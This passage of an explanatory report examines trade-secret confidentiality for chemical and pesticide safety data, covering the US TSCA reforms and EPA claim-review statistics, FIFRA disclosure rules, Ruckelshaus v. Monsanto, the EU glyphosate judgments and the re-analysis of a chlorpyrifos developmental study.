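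CDC's limit thus held up, and the evidence does not show that Eastman's secrecy led anyone to drink dangerous water after the water company lifted its order. The secrecy did cause delay on the first night, and it left residents with a limit that no independent scientist could check. In April 2014, 54% of telephone survey respondents still thought the water was unsafe. Secrecy does not fully explain this, since many of them could smell MCHM at concentrations far below the limit, and Freedom had raised its estimate of the leak from at most 2,500 gallons to 10,000.

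CSB's recommendations dealt mainly with preparation. In *Freedom Industries Chemical Release* (2017), CSB asked American Water, the water company's parent, to list the hazardous chemicals stored near its most vulnerable intakes, find out whether its plants could detect and remove them, and plan for any chemicals the plants could not remove. It also asked Eastman to add the new findings on fetal growth to its safety sheet. Eastman had done so by November 2017, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. CSB did not recommend that manufacturers publish their existing studies before an accident.

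### "Inert" pesticide ingredients

With pesticides, by contrast, buyers know the product but not everything in it. US law calls an ingredient active if it kills, repels or otherwise controls the pest, and inert if it does not. Inert ingredients include solvents, preservatives and substances that help the product stick to leaves, and they can still be toxic to people. A label must name the active ingredients but can usually give the inert ones as a single combined percentage.

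A farmworker may therefore be unable to learn whether the spray he uses contains a particular solvent, even if a toxicologist has published a study naming it. The pesticide statute, reproduced on OpenJurist, generally prohibits EPA from publishing trade secrets. It lets the agency reveal a product's formula to other federal agencies it consults, at a public hearing or in findings of fact, but only when necessary to carry out the law.

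Manufacturers have a real interest in keeping their recipes secret, because two brands may contain the same active ingredient and the other ingredients may make one work better. But a rival with a good laboratory can often identify much of a product's contents, while a farmworker cannot. Secrecy may therefore keep more information from the people exposed to the product than from the competitors it is meant to exclude.

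### Better generic names and access for doctors

A name that reveals a new molecule can be valuable, but it is worth much less once the company has patented the substance, since patents are public, or once competitors can buy a sample and analyse it. EPA asks companies that claim confidentiality in a notice of substantial risk about both points, and about whether the information already appears in advertisements or safety sheets. Honest answers would distinguish most of the valuable names from those that companies withhold out of habit.

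When a name deserves protection, a more specific generic name can give readers some of the missing information. Since 2016 TSCA has required a company that hides a chemical's identity to supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the confidential features. "Polyglycol ethers" covers a large family of chemicals, but "glycol phenyl ethers" would have brought a toxicologist much closer to the main ingredient of PPH, propylene glycol phenyl ether. Even a good generic name can mislead, because chemicals with similar structures can differ greatly in toxicity. For example, "simple alcohol" describes both the ethanol in alcoholic drinks and methanol, which can cause blindness.

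The other remedy is to give the exact name to the people who most need it. The old TSCA already required EPA to disclose confidential information when this was necessary to protect health against an unreasonable risk, though Denison says the agency rarely used that power. The 2016 amendments gave doctors, nurses, poison centres and emergency responders a right to ask for such information. They must explain in writing why they need it and agree to keep it confidential, but in an emergency they can do this after they receive it.

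This helps a doctor treat a patient who has handled a known product, but not when nobody has told the doctor what was in the tank, as happened with PPH. A doctor who has promised confidentiality also cannot publish the name to warn other doctors whose patients have the same symptoms.

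## What compulsory review changed: US chemical law since 2016

More specific generic names and access for doctors were two parts of a larger repair. On 22 June 2016 the Lautenberg Act amended TSCA. Companies could still keep real secrets, but they now had to justify most claims, and EPA had to check many of them. Each main change answers a weakness in the 1976 design:

| Before 2016 | Since 2016 |
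|---|---|
| A company could often make a claim by ticking a box | It must give its reasons for most claims when it files, and certify them |
| EPA challenged very few claims | EPA must decide within 90 days on all claims to the identity of a chemical on the market, and on at least 25% of most other claims |
| Most claims never ended | Most new claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them |
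| Outsiders could not tell whether two filings concerned the same secret chemical | EPA must give each secret chemical a public identifier |
| State officials could rarely see the files | States, doctors and emergency responders can obtain confidential data on certain conditions |

A company must also have a reasonable basis for concluding that disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position. TSCA contains much the same test that the Supreme Court removed from FOIA in 2019. The company must also reasonably believe that competitors could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering, which for a chemical usually means analysing a sample. Denison complains in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* that EPA avoided mentioning the reverse-engineering condition in its reviews until a court intervened in April 2019.

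Congress exempted several kinds of information from these duties. A company need not give reasons for hiding a manufacturing process, sales information, the names of suppliers and customers, the full composition of a mixture, specific uses, production volumes, or the identity of a chemical that is not yet on the market. EPA does not routinely review these claims, and they do not expire. Many of the claims probably protect real secrets, but the exemptions also give companies a reason to describe other information as process or sales information.

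The public identifier is a code that EPA attaches to every filing about a given secret chemical. If a notice of nerve damage in rats and a study of harm to fish concern the same substance, the code lets a reader see this without knowing the substance's name.

### What the 2023 rule added

EPA took until 2023 to put most of the procedures in one place. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) requires electronic filing, sets out the certification and generic name that a company must supply, and makes companies keep their contact details current so that EPA can reach them about a claim. EPA estimated that the rule would cost the public about $273,000 in the first year and $46,000 in each later year, counting only what it added to existing duties.

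The most disputed question was what counts as part of a health and safety study. EPA interpreted the statute's phrase "underlying information" as information on which the study is based. It excluded other details that may appear in the same document, such as the names of laboratory staff, internal product codes and marketing plans. Some commenters wanted more exclusions, while others argued that the law allowed none.

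Most of the exclusions are harmless, and EPA had applied many of them for years. But the rule also lets a company claim its own name as confidential, and the laboratory's name if the company owns the laboratory or is closely related to it. Readers may then be unable to tell that the maker tested its own product, which is one of the first things an independent inspector would want to know.

### A slow start

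Early enforcement was poor. In early 2018, twenty months after the law changed, *No justification*, by Schwarz and Denison, described what EPA sent when EDF requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals. Only 19 of the 69 files contained a document giving reasons for the company's confidentiality claims, and in one file the company had redacted the reason. Companies had redacted all or part of 55 of the 78 health and safety studies in the files, but had given reasons covering only six of the studies.

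Companies used the exemptions freely. Eight of the 19 that gave reasons said their safety data sheets were exempt as "marketing and sales information", and five of those eight had blacked out the entire sheet. A safety data sheet contains first-aid instructions and advice on protective equipment, so the description is hard to take seriously. Schwarz and Denison also picked ten files at random from those that gave no reasons. In six, the company had redacted the chemical's general category of use, which TSCA requires EPA to publish.

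EDF had long campaigned for disclosure, and some companies may have sent EPA reasons for their confidentiality claims that never reached the public file. Those reasons would not have justified the blank studies, though, because the law protected so little of what was in them. Schwarz and Denison complained that the new duties had made so little difference, but they did not think matters had become worse since 2016.

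Congress required decisions within 90 days, but EPA did not present its first ones until December 2019, three and a half years after that requirement was passed. It listed 667 decisions, of which 91.3% were full approvals. For 608 of them it gave the same explanation, that the company's reasons "adequately supported all CBI claims". This explanation did not show what the company had hidden or why EPA had agreed. In one case, Denison found that EPA had approved every claim in a file where one blank page replaced an eight-page safety data sheet.

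EPA was also late in publishing the identifiers. It published 449 of them that month. Denison compared the list with 369 chemicals that had gone into production under generic names since the reform, and found no identifier for half of the chemicals.

### What EPA's figures show

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* reports 10,693 final determinations for cases received from June 2016 to 1 April 2025. EPA approved all the claims it reviewed in 6,483 cases (61%), denied all of them in 3,042 (28%), and approved some and denied others in 1,168 (11%). It closed another 6,814 cases without needing to decide, usually because all the claims were exempt. In 573 of these, the company had withdrawn its claims.

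EPA's table lists 17,364 cases as still under review, which cannot be right, because adding the closed cases would give 34,871 and EPA's total is 25,027. The true figure is probably 7,364. In the October 2024 edition of the table, a footnote mark, "1", stands just before the corresponding figure of 7,121, and the same mark has almost certainly run into the later number. With 7,364, the parts add up to 24,871, which is still 156 short of the total, while the parts of the October table exceed its total by 112. EPA warns that it may need to correct its figures. These errors are under 1%, so they do not affect the shares approved and denied, and they leave little doubt that between 7,000 and 8,000 cases were waiting.

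The approval rate also fell sharply over time. Subtracting the October figures from the April ones gives a rough picture of the decisions in between:

| | First decisions, December 2019 | All decisions, cases received to April 2025 | Net additions, October 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 91% | 61% | 32% |
| Split | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| Denied in full | 2% | 28% | 42% |
| Number of decisions | 667 | 10,693 | 464 |

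EPA may have become stricter, or it may have started reviewing a different kind of claim. The last column covers few cases and could include corrections to older cases. Even so, the early figures were a bad guide to how many claims EPA would uphold on review.

A denial does not always mean that the information was never secret. *TSCA Litigation Update* (Estreicher and Payne, 2025) describes the first appeal against a denial, brought by Burgess Pigment, which makes a form of the clay kaolin. In 2020 EPA denied Burgess's confidentiality claim for the identity of substances used in the product, because another company had not claimed the same identity in its own report. Burgess replied that no other company had disclosed it. In 2025 EPA added that Burgess had failed to make a claim when EPA updated the Inventory, a procedural failure that does not show what competitors know.

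A company has about 30 days to go to court before EPA discloses the information. If it does, EPA must wait for the judge's ruling. Estreicher and Payne discuss only one such appeal, Burgess's, among some 3,000 full denials. This suggests that companies seldom valued the information enough to fight for it, which fits how readily they had dropped claims in the 1990s. It does not prove that the other denials were correct, because litigation is expensive.

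### The first claims expire

Ten years after the amendments, the first claims made under them reached their expiry dates. The process, which EPA set out in *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), works as follows:

1. At least 60 days before a claim expires, EPA notifies the company by posting a public list, sending an electronic message, or both.
2. A company that wants to keep the secret applies at least 30 days before the expiry date and explains why it needs more time.
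3. EPA reviews the request and grants up to ten more years or refuses. If it refuses, the company has another 30 days' notice in which to sue.
4. If the company does not apply in time, EPA may publish the information without further warning.

All of this depends on EPA keeping to its timetable. If EPA is late in sending the notice or finishing its review, the information stays secret until it does so.

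For a chemical's identity, the ten years run from the first claim approved for any company since the amendments. A company that first claimed the name in 2024 may have to justify that claim in 2026. The limit does not apply to claims companies made before June 2016, so it sets no expiry date for most of the files the Hampshire consultants studied. EPA must separately review the secret names of chemicals in active use on the Inventory, including older ones. It postponed the deadline from February 2024 to February 2026, and in 2024 computer faults delayed about half of the 520 decisions it had planned to send.

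EPA published its first list of expiring confidentiality claims on 24 April 2026. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases List Of Expiring CBI Claims Under TSCA* (2026), it contained 294 submissions with claims expiring between 22 June and 31 July. The firm, which advises chemical companies, used this to estimate that there would be more than 3,000 such submissions a year. It counted the period as roughly five weeks, but the period was nearer six, which lowers the estimate to about 2,700. Neither figure allows for peaks, and EPA expects claims for many chemical identities to expire together in 2028, according to its *CBI Claim Expiration*.

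Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the first claims had begun to expire by late June. EPA's lists show which claims are due to expire, but not which ones companies renewed, which lapsed, or what EPA then published. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the ten-year limit is making more information public or only adding paperwork.

Industry's objections were mostly practical. Steptoe, another law firm, reports that companies worried about missing a notice, keeping track of old claims after staff had left, and the amount of paperwork. They suggested that EPA group claims by chemical instead of by submission. These concerns are fair, because after ten years the person who filed a claim may have retired and the company may have changed hands, and information disclosed because someone missed a notice can't be made secret again. The first list made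 these problems worse by giving case numbers without company names, as the National Law Review noted, though EPA later added a list of companies.

According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a company renewing a confidentiality claim can rely on the reasons it gave in its original filing, except for a chemical's identity, where it can write new reasons or point to those in another submission. This saves work but weakens the check, because reasons written in 2016 cannot show that a secret still matters in 2026, when the company may have patented the substance or stopped making it.

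### What the reviews achieved and what they cost

Compulsory review has exposed far more weak claims than the old system did. By April 2025 EPA had rejected at least some of the claims in 4,210 cases, or about 480 a year, whereas in 2005 it was challenging about 14 claims a year. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished and What Comes Next*, an article from the law firm Wiley, credits the reform with "far greater public transparency" and calls the review programme rigorous. This assessment is too generous for the first few years, but the later denial rates make it more plausible.

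There is less evidence that companies now make better claims. They knew they had to give reasons and that EPA would review every claim to keep the name of a chemical on the market secret, yet about two in five of the decided cases still contained at least one claim that failed. In the earlier inequality, Congress had made review more likely and claiming more burdensome, but a company whose claim fails usually loses only a secret it was not entitled to keep.

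The wait for a decision can be long. Between October 2024 and April 2025, EPA received 1,948 new cases and closed 1,437. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about two and a half years even if no new cases arrived. More than a quarter of all cases since 2016 needed no decision, but staff had to screen them to find that out. EPA must now also review every renewal request, rather than a 25% sample.

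EPA's review also does not let anyone else inspect the files. EDF sued the agency in 2020, and the court ordered it to hand over about 84 complete premanufacture notices by 23 March 2026, with restrictions on their use. EPA missed the deadline and asked the court to suspend its order because Arkema, one of the companies that had filed the notices, had sued to stop the disclosure. Steptoe described both cases as still pending.

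Information stays secret until EPA acts, so delay harms the public more than the company. This default is defensible, because if Congress had required automatic publication after 90 days, companies would have lost genuine secrets whenever EPA was late. But when there are too few reviewers, outsiders can wait almost as long under a strict law as under a lax one.

Funding for reviewers is uncertain. Early in 2026 both houses of Congress held hearings on draft bills to renew EPA's power to charge companies fees under TSCA, but Congress put off the wider changes as the midterm elections approached. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that a temporary spending law instead extended the power by about ten weeks, to 11 December 2026.

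## Safety data as company property: the pesticide disputes

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires pesticide makers to register each product with EPA and supply studies of its effects on people and the environment, whereas under the Toxic Substances Control Act a company could often sell a new chemical without testing it. Pesticide makers therefore own large collections of safety tests, and they have long argued that the Constitution protects those tests as property.

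Pesticide testing is expensive. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted under FIFRA, the federal pesticide law. An average company tested about 20,000 chemicals for every active ingredient it brought to market, and might wait 14 to 22 years for a return.

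A rival that wants to sell a copy of a pesticide needs the same evidence of safety, and it saves most of the time and money if it can use the first company's studies. *Disclosure of Pesticide Safety Data* (Safir and Davis, 1982), a lawyers' account of the dispute, describes two further worries, that competitors might use published studies to register copies in other countries and that they might find clues in them to a company's research plans.

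The U.S. Department of Justice answered this in its *Reply Brief for the Appellant*, filed in Monsanto's case. It pointed out that if Congress repealed FIFRA, anyone could copy an unpatented pesticide without testing it, so nobody would need Monsanto's studies to compete. Any market for the data was therefore largely a product of the registration rules. This is mostly right, although Monsanto also used its data to develop new products.

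### Industrial Bio-Test

Pesticide makers often paid outside laboratories to do their testing. The largest private one was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) of Illinois. In 1976 FDA inspectors on a routine visit found that IBT's raw data did not match its reports, according to *Testing fraud* (2005), a background paper by Monsanto, an IBT customer. EPA then ordered an audit of every IBT study that supported a pesticide registration. The invalid studies included some toxicology studies of Monsanto's original Roundup weedkiller, and Monsanto repeated them.

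In 1981 prosecutors charged four former IBT employees with giving EPA false data. The charges concerned cancer tests on mice for two pesticides, and IBT had also studied another 200 active ingredients in the early 1970s (Hoffman, *Four indicted for falsifying safety data*). A federal court convicted three former officials in October 1983. Days later EPA (1983) acknowledged that it had registered some pesticides using IBT's data and that many of them had needed lengthy retesting. It also set standards for how laboratories must run tests and keep records.

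According to The Christian Science Monitor's *3 former officials found guilty in lab fraud case*, later tests by other laboratories proved the products in the case safe. If so, the fraud hid no danger in those products, but nobody could have known that until someone repeated the tests.

EPA had been free to read IBT's reports but had still relied on false ones. Unions and environmental groups concluded that scientists outside the government should see the studies too. Safir and Davis report that in April 1982 two of these groups complained that about 200 pesticides registered on the basis of IBT studies were still in use and that outsiders could not get the studies.

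The FDA caught IBT by comparing the laboratory's reports with its raw data. Access to the reports alone might not have exposed the fraud, because a careful forger can write an internally consistent report. Outsiders trying to detect similar fraud would need the underlying records as well.

### The 1972 and 1978 amendments

When Congress passed FIFRA in 1947, it prohibited officials from revealing product formulas but did not mention safety data. The Department of Agriculture, which ran the programme until 1970, kept the data confidential in practice.

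In 1972 Congress required EPA to make the data behind a registration public within 30 days of registering the product, but prohibited it from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The same amendments let EPA rely on one company's data when considering another company's application if the second company offered to pay. But if the data were trade secrets, EPA could not use them for a rival without the owner's consent.

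The outcome then depended on the meaning of "trade secret", which Congress had not defined. EPA thought the term covered mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued, and several judges preferred the broader definition in general trade-secret law, which could cover toxicity tests. A company could therefore use a single trade-secret claim to keep its studies from toxicologists and to stop rivals from relying on those studies.

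Congress separated these two effects in 1978 by putting new limits on rivals' use of the data in one part of the law and opening the data to the public in another. The U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* still provides that the methods and results of tests on a registered pesticide "shall be available for disclosure to the public". But EPA may not disclose manufacturing processes or the identity of inert ingredients unless it finds disclosure necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

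The rule applies only to pesticides that EPA has registered, now or in the past, so outside scientists cannot use it to read the studies on a new product while EPA is still deciding whether to allow it on the market.

Four years after the amendments, Safir and Davis found that EPA had barely begun to carry out the disclosure rule. Companies had gone to court again, arguing that publication would take their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. One of them, Mobay, compared its research to a private library and complained that Congress had left it "only a library card". By 1982 the companies had not persuaded the courts that the rule was unconstitutional, but they had obtained temporary court orders and agreements with EPA that kept many studies closed while the cases continued, a delay that benefited them considerably.

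The industry also tried to change the rule, proposing that outsiders read the data in special reading rooms, often as summaries prepared by the companies. Unions and environmental groups objected that they could not check a company's conclusions from its own summary. EPA's deputy head warned Congress that the plan could destroy public confidence in the agency's decisions. The sponsors dropped it, and in August 1982 the House of Representatives passed a milder bill that would have let readers discuss a study freely but barred them from giving a verbatim copy to a pesticide producer. Neither proposal is in the statute today.

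In 1983 a federal judge in Missouri sided with Monsanto, declared the 1978 rules unconstitutional and permanently barred EPA from applying them. He reasoned that EPA registration and the product's label gave the public all the assurance it needed, even though the IBT case had shown that EPA could register a product on the basis of fraudulent tests.

### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment in June 1984, nearly six years after Congress passed the disclosure rule. But it agreed with Monsanto that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property, as Missouri's did, and that the government must pay if it takes one.

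Whether the government had taken anything was a separate question. The Court answered it by asking whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted the data. A company's own hope was not enough. The answer therefore depended on what the law had promised at the time:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide statute promised | If EPA publishes the data or uses them for a rival |
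|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for trade secrets that the company had marked | Possibly a taking, for which the government must pay |
| From 1 October 1978 | Only the limited protection in the 1978 amendments | No taking |

The studies in all three rows could be equally costly and secret. The middle period differed because Congress had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto had handed over its data on those terms. After 1978 the company knew in advance that EPA could publish its safety data, so it accepted the conditions when it submitted the data in return for permission to sell a pesticide.

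Even for the middle period, Monsanto did not win the right to keep its studies confidential. The Court held that the remedy for a taking should be money, so the Missouri judge should not have stopped EPA from acting. To be paid, a company would have to show that the data were trade secrets under state law, that it had marked them as such when it submitted them, and that EPA had broken the promise in the 1972 law. If EPA had used the data for a rival, any payment from the rival would count towards the compensation.

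Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. Officials had kept such studies confidential before 1972, and the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that makes officials cautious about releasing company papers, already covered them. She saw no reason why the pesticide statute's promise of confidentiality, which carried almost no penalty, should create a stronger expectation than a general law whose violation was punishable by prison. Her criticism has some force, but the criminal statute forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise, so companies always faced the possibility that Congress would later authorise disclosure. The majority thought this especially likely in an industry that had long worried the public.

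The Court also limited the losses a company can claim. If a published study reveals harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product, the government owes the company nothing for the lost sales, because the company has not lost its advantage over competitors. A company that wants secrecy only because its results are bad therefore has no property claim under this decision.

### What the decision means for later laws

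A legislature that wants outsiders to see safety data is in a much stronger legal position if it makes disclosure a condition before companies submit anything. If it promises secrecy first, it may still be able to publish the data later, but it may have to compensate the companies. The amount would be hard to predict because a court would have to decide how much the lost advantage was worth.

Officials should therefore be careful about what they promise. The pre-1972 data were easier to open than the data from the following six years because the statute had contained no provision on their confidentiality. A broad assurance of confidentiality can make a later reform expensive, even if it may seem an easy way to win an industry's cooperation.

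The decision supports only some of the disclosure rules that a government announces in advance. The Court required the conditions to be rationally connected to a legitimate government interest. It also stressed that Monsanto received a valuable right in exchange, to sell in the United States, and could have kept its secrets by selling only abroad. This argument is weaker when a government demands data about a product that needs no licence, which also matters for the property claims of AI developers.

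### The statement a reader must sign

Congress left one substantial barrier in place in 1978. Unless the company that owns the data agrees, EPA may not knowingly give it to anyone who works for a business that makes or sells pesticides outside the United States, or who intends to pass the data to one. EPA enforces this with a form, the *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status*. Anyone who wants to see the data must declare that they do not work for such a business and do not want the data in order to deliver or sell it to one. They must also promise not to purposefully deliver the data to such a business or "negligently cause" someone else to do so. EPA still required the form in July 2026.

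The promise is easy to keep for someone who only wants to read a study, but much harder for a scientist who wants to publish, because employees of multinational companies also read journals and websites. In a 1987 court filing, *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, U.S. Department of Justice lawyers interpreted the ban on EPA's own disclosures as covering those made "indirectly by general publication". If the reader's promise has the same scope, a scientist may break it by posting the measurements from a rat study online.

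The statute does not specify whether a scientist may publish conclusions drawn from the data. Conclusions alone would give a foreign competitor little help with registration, so publishing them without the measurements is probably safer. But then other scientists cannot check the work unless they each apply to EPA and sign the form too. This seriously hinders the kind of re-analysis that scientists later carried out on the insecticide chlorpyrifos.

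The penalties are also unclear. The form warns of prosecution for false statements, but that may not cover someone who signs honestly and publishes a year later. However, the U.S. Code still lets companies sue under other laws for wrongful disclosure of trade secrets, and it requires EPA to tell the company who has seen its data and whom they represent. A university researcher without a legal budget might reasonably decide not to take the risk.

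The one exception is that EPA may disclose information to anyone in a public proceeding if the information is relevant to whether a pesticide causes unreasonable harm. This helps when EPA is already examining the pesticide, but not when an outsider is trying to persuade it to start.

### The European glyphosate judgments

In Europe, the most important test of secrecy for pesticide data concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto originally patented. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the European Union, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. EFSA attributed the difference partly to studies that it had considered and IARC had not assessed. Some of these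 were unpublished, so outsiders could not tell whether they justified EFSA's conclusion.

When four members of the European Parliament asked for the studies, EFSA released the raw data and tabulated findings from 75 unpublished studies, according to the EU General Court's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019). It withheld the sections on methods and experimental conditions and the discussion of the results. EFSA argued that disclosing them could seriously harm the companies that had paid for the studies, and that scientists could check its assessment with what they already had. Scientists therefore had the measurements, which toxicologists working from a summary after the Elk River spill had lacked, but not a full account of how the laboratories had produced them.

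EU law normally lets an institution withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. But the institution cannot rely on commercial interests if the information "relates to emissions into the environment", because the law then presumes that an overriding public interest exists. The court therefore had to decide whether laboratory studies of rats and mice relate to emissions.

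The General Court held that the glyphosate studies relate to emissions into the environment. Farmers release glyphosate deliberately, and it leaves residues in plants, water and food. The public is entitled to know the effects of those emissions as well as their size, and the studies were done to find out whether glyphosate causes cancer. The Court annulled EFSA's refusal to disclose the 12 studies still in dispute, which the applicants considered the most crucial. It did not weigh the companies' investment against the public interest, because the law had already settled that question in favour of disclosure.

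EFSA had objected that the animals received far higher doses than people would. The Court replied that a study's purpose matters more than its laboratory conditions. But it accepted that a test designed to study the effects of a dose well above the permitted maximum would not relate to emissions. This distinction is thin, and a company might try to describe a future study as that kind of test to keep it confidential. That would be difficult for a cancer study, because EU rules require such studies to assess the danger to people.

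On the same day, the Court ruled in favor of Anthony Tweedale, an environmental consultant, in a similar case. He had asked for two studies on pregnant rabbits that regulators had used to calculate how much glyphosate a person can safely consume each day. Morvillo (2019), in *The General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies*, notes that the Court had never before treated toxicity and cancer studies from a pesticide application as information about emissions.

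She was unsure how far the judgments would reach. The judges' general remarks about openness and democratic accountability could apply equally to medicines or industrial chemicals. But the legal rule depends on emissions, and the Court emphasised that pesticides are unusual because users release them on purpose, so the narrower reading seems safer. Companies also keep some protection for pesticide information, since the Court accepted that even information directly linked to emissions does not always fall within the rule.

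### Paying for data instead of hiding them

The 1978 amendments show how a law can protect a company's investment without keeping its studies secret. Anyone who signs the form may read the safety data, but a rival may not freely use them to obtain a US registration. The terms, as they stood when the Supreme Court reviewed them in 1984, worked as follows:

1. For ten years after EPA first registered a pesticide with a new active ingredient, EPA could not use the original company's data to support a rival's application without that company's permission.
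2. After that, and until fifteen years after the company had submitted the data, EPA could use them if the rival offered to pay. If the two could not agree on a price, either could demand binding arbitration.
3. Once both periods had ended, EPA could use the data for any applicant without payment.

If a company submitted its studies in 1980 and EPA registered the pesticide in 1982, the company would have exclusive use of the studies until 1992, and rivals would have to pay to use them until 1995. The company could not use negotiations over the price to keep a rival out, because EPA did not delay the rival's registration during the dispute, and the company lost its right to payment if it refused to take part.

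This arrangement deals with only one of the reasons a company might want secrecy. US law treats each of them differently:

| What the company fears | What US law provides |
|---|---|
| A rival uses the data to register a copy in the United States | Exclusive use, then payment |
| A rival uses the data to register a copy abroad | The reader's signed statement |
| A rival learns how to make the product | Secrecy for manufacturing processes and, usually, inert ingredients |
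| Customers learn that the product is harmful | No protection |

Only the second and third fears are reasons to keep information from rivals, and only the second conflicts much with publishing safety results. A company that receives exclusive use of a toxicity study, or payment for it, has no good reason to hide the study from the public merely because it was expensive.

Congress also expected the scheme to stop companies from repeating costly studies and to help new competitors enter the market. Monsanto complained that the law gave arbitrators no clear standard for setting a fair price. The Supreme Court did not rule on that complaint, because no arbitration over Monsanto's data had yet occurred. Under exclusive use, farmers may pay more while rivals have to wait or duplicate the tests.

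It is harder to tell whether disclosure discourages research. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that Monsanto had continued to expand its research and submit data after 1978. But lawsuits had kept much of the data closed during those years, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. Monsanto had invested under the threat of disclosure but had little experience of disclosure itself.

The least satisfactory part of the scheme is its protection against rivals using the studies to register products abroad. The United States cannot make a foreign regulator charge a rival for using Monsanto's studies, so Congress instead restricted readers in the United States, including scientists with no commercial interest. If other countries also made rivals pay for the data they relied on, US companies would lose much less when a study was published, and there would be little need for the signed statement.

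## What outsiders found in the pesticide files

The insecticide chlorpyrifos is an example of what a re-analysis can add even when regulators have had the original study for years. According to *Chlorpyrifos and Chlorpyrifos-Oxon* (Kalenik, Zaczek and Rodacka, 2026), it went on sale in the United States in 1965 and was one of the world's best-selling pesticides by the 1990s. In 1997 and 1998, a commercial laboratory paid by the manufacturer tested whether chlorpyrifos harms the developing brain.

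The laboratory gave pregnant rats 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams of the pesticide per kilogram of body weight a day, from the sixth day of pregnancy until their pups were 11 days old. It measured nine dimensions of the pups' brains and tested how the young rats moved, learned and reacted to noise. It concluded that the two lower doses had no effect on the brain or behaviour. At the highest dose, the pups' brains were lighter and smaller in several regions, but their mothers were also ill and ate less. The laboratory attributed these changes in the pups to undernutrition. The manufacturer was still giving regulators the laboratory's conclusions in 2015.

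### A smaller cerebellum

A journal article summarised the study in 2000. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean noticed signs in the published figures that female pups at every dose had a smaller cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. They obtained the full report under freedom-of-information law and re-analysed the raw data in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (2018).

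Relative to brain weight, the cerebellum was 8–11% shorter in the low- and middle-dose pups than in the controls. The difference was statistically significant in both sexes, at doses that had not made the mothers generally ill. The laboratory's report did not include this comparison.

The laboratory had instead averaged the changes across all the brain regions of the high-dose pups. The average was close to the fall in brain weight, and the laboratory took this as a sign that undernutrition had shrunk the whole brain evenly. But an average can hide damage to a single region. If the cerebellum shrinks by 10% and the other eight measurements stay the same, the average falls by only about 1%. Dividing each measurement by brain weight would reveal such damage, but the laboratory did this for only a few.

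Even the better method can mislead at the highest dose, where the cerebellum was 9–14% shorter but brain weight had fallen by a similar amount, so the ratio looked almost normal. A reader who looked only at the ratios might conclude that chlorpyrifos harmed the cerebellum at low doses but not at the highest.

Mie and colleagues also found that a positive control had failed. A laboratory runs a positive control to show that its tests can detect a substance known to be harmful. In this case, the laboratory exposed developing rats to lead nitrate and found no effect on their behaviour, although lead is well known to harm the developing brain. The laboratory's failure to find behavioural effects from chlorpyrifos is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

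### The manufacturer's reply

Scientists from Dow, Corteva and the testing company Charles River defended the study in a reply, Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues' *Letter to the editor regarding "Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides"* (2019). Their main argument was that the low- and middle-dose brains had spent an extra 39 days in preservative, which shrinks tissue, because the laboratory had processed the control and high-dose brains first, as was then standard. The scientists thought this probably explained the shorter cerebellums.

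This objection is serious because it would explain why the cerebellum was about equally short at two doses that differed more than threefold. But the letter does not say how much a brain shrinks in 39 days, or whether the cerebellum shrinks more than other regions. The objection also undermines the laboratory's conclusion, because if the low- and middle-dose brains were not comparable with the controls, the measurements cannot show that those doses are harmless either.

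Juberg and colleagues added that the brain tissue looked normal under the microscope, that the rats behaved normally, and that the middle-dose differences had disappeared by adulthood. The last point conflicts with an EPA review, which found a smaller parietal cortex, another brain region, in adult females at the middle dose. To explain the failed control, they suggested that too little lead had reached the pups or that the worst-affected pups had died before birth. They also noted that the laboratory had run successful controls with three other substances. Those controls are evidence that its staff were competent, but they do not show that the tests would have detected subtle harm from lead.

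The reply is more convincing on statistics. Mie and colleagues had complained that the analysis was changed after the study without explanation. According to the reply, EPA had suggested the changes.

The two sides also disagreed about a 2015 study of a related insecticide, chlorpyrifos-methyl, in which 40 of 80 measurements of cerebellum height were missing. The manufacturer's side replied that pathologists routinely discard measurements from badly cut sections, without knowing which dose an animal received. Keeping pathologists unaware of the dose is a reasonable precaution against bias, but the laboratory's report explained only 40% of the missing measurements. Losing half the measurements also made the study less likely to detect a real effect.

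Grandjean was joint editor-in-chief of the journal that published the re-analysis, which is a reason to want a second opinion. European regulators soon provided one.

### What regulators did with the same study

In April 2019, experts from EFSA and the EU's member states met to discuss whether chlorpyrifos should stay on the market. Spain, which had assessed the application for the EU, had proposed 1 milligram as a safe dose for the pups' brains. According to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019), the experts paid particular attention to the re-analysis. All but one agreed that the study showed harm at the lowest dose, 0.3 milligrams. They knew about the failed control and other departures from the guidelines, but most still thought the findings were relevant.

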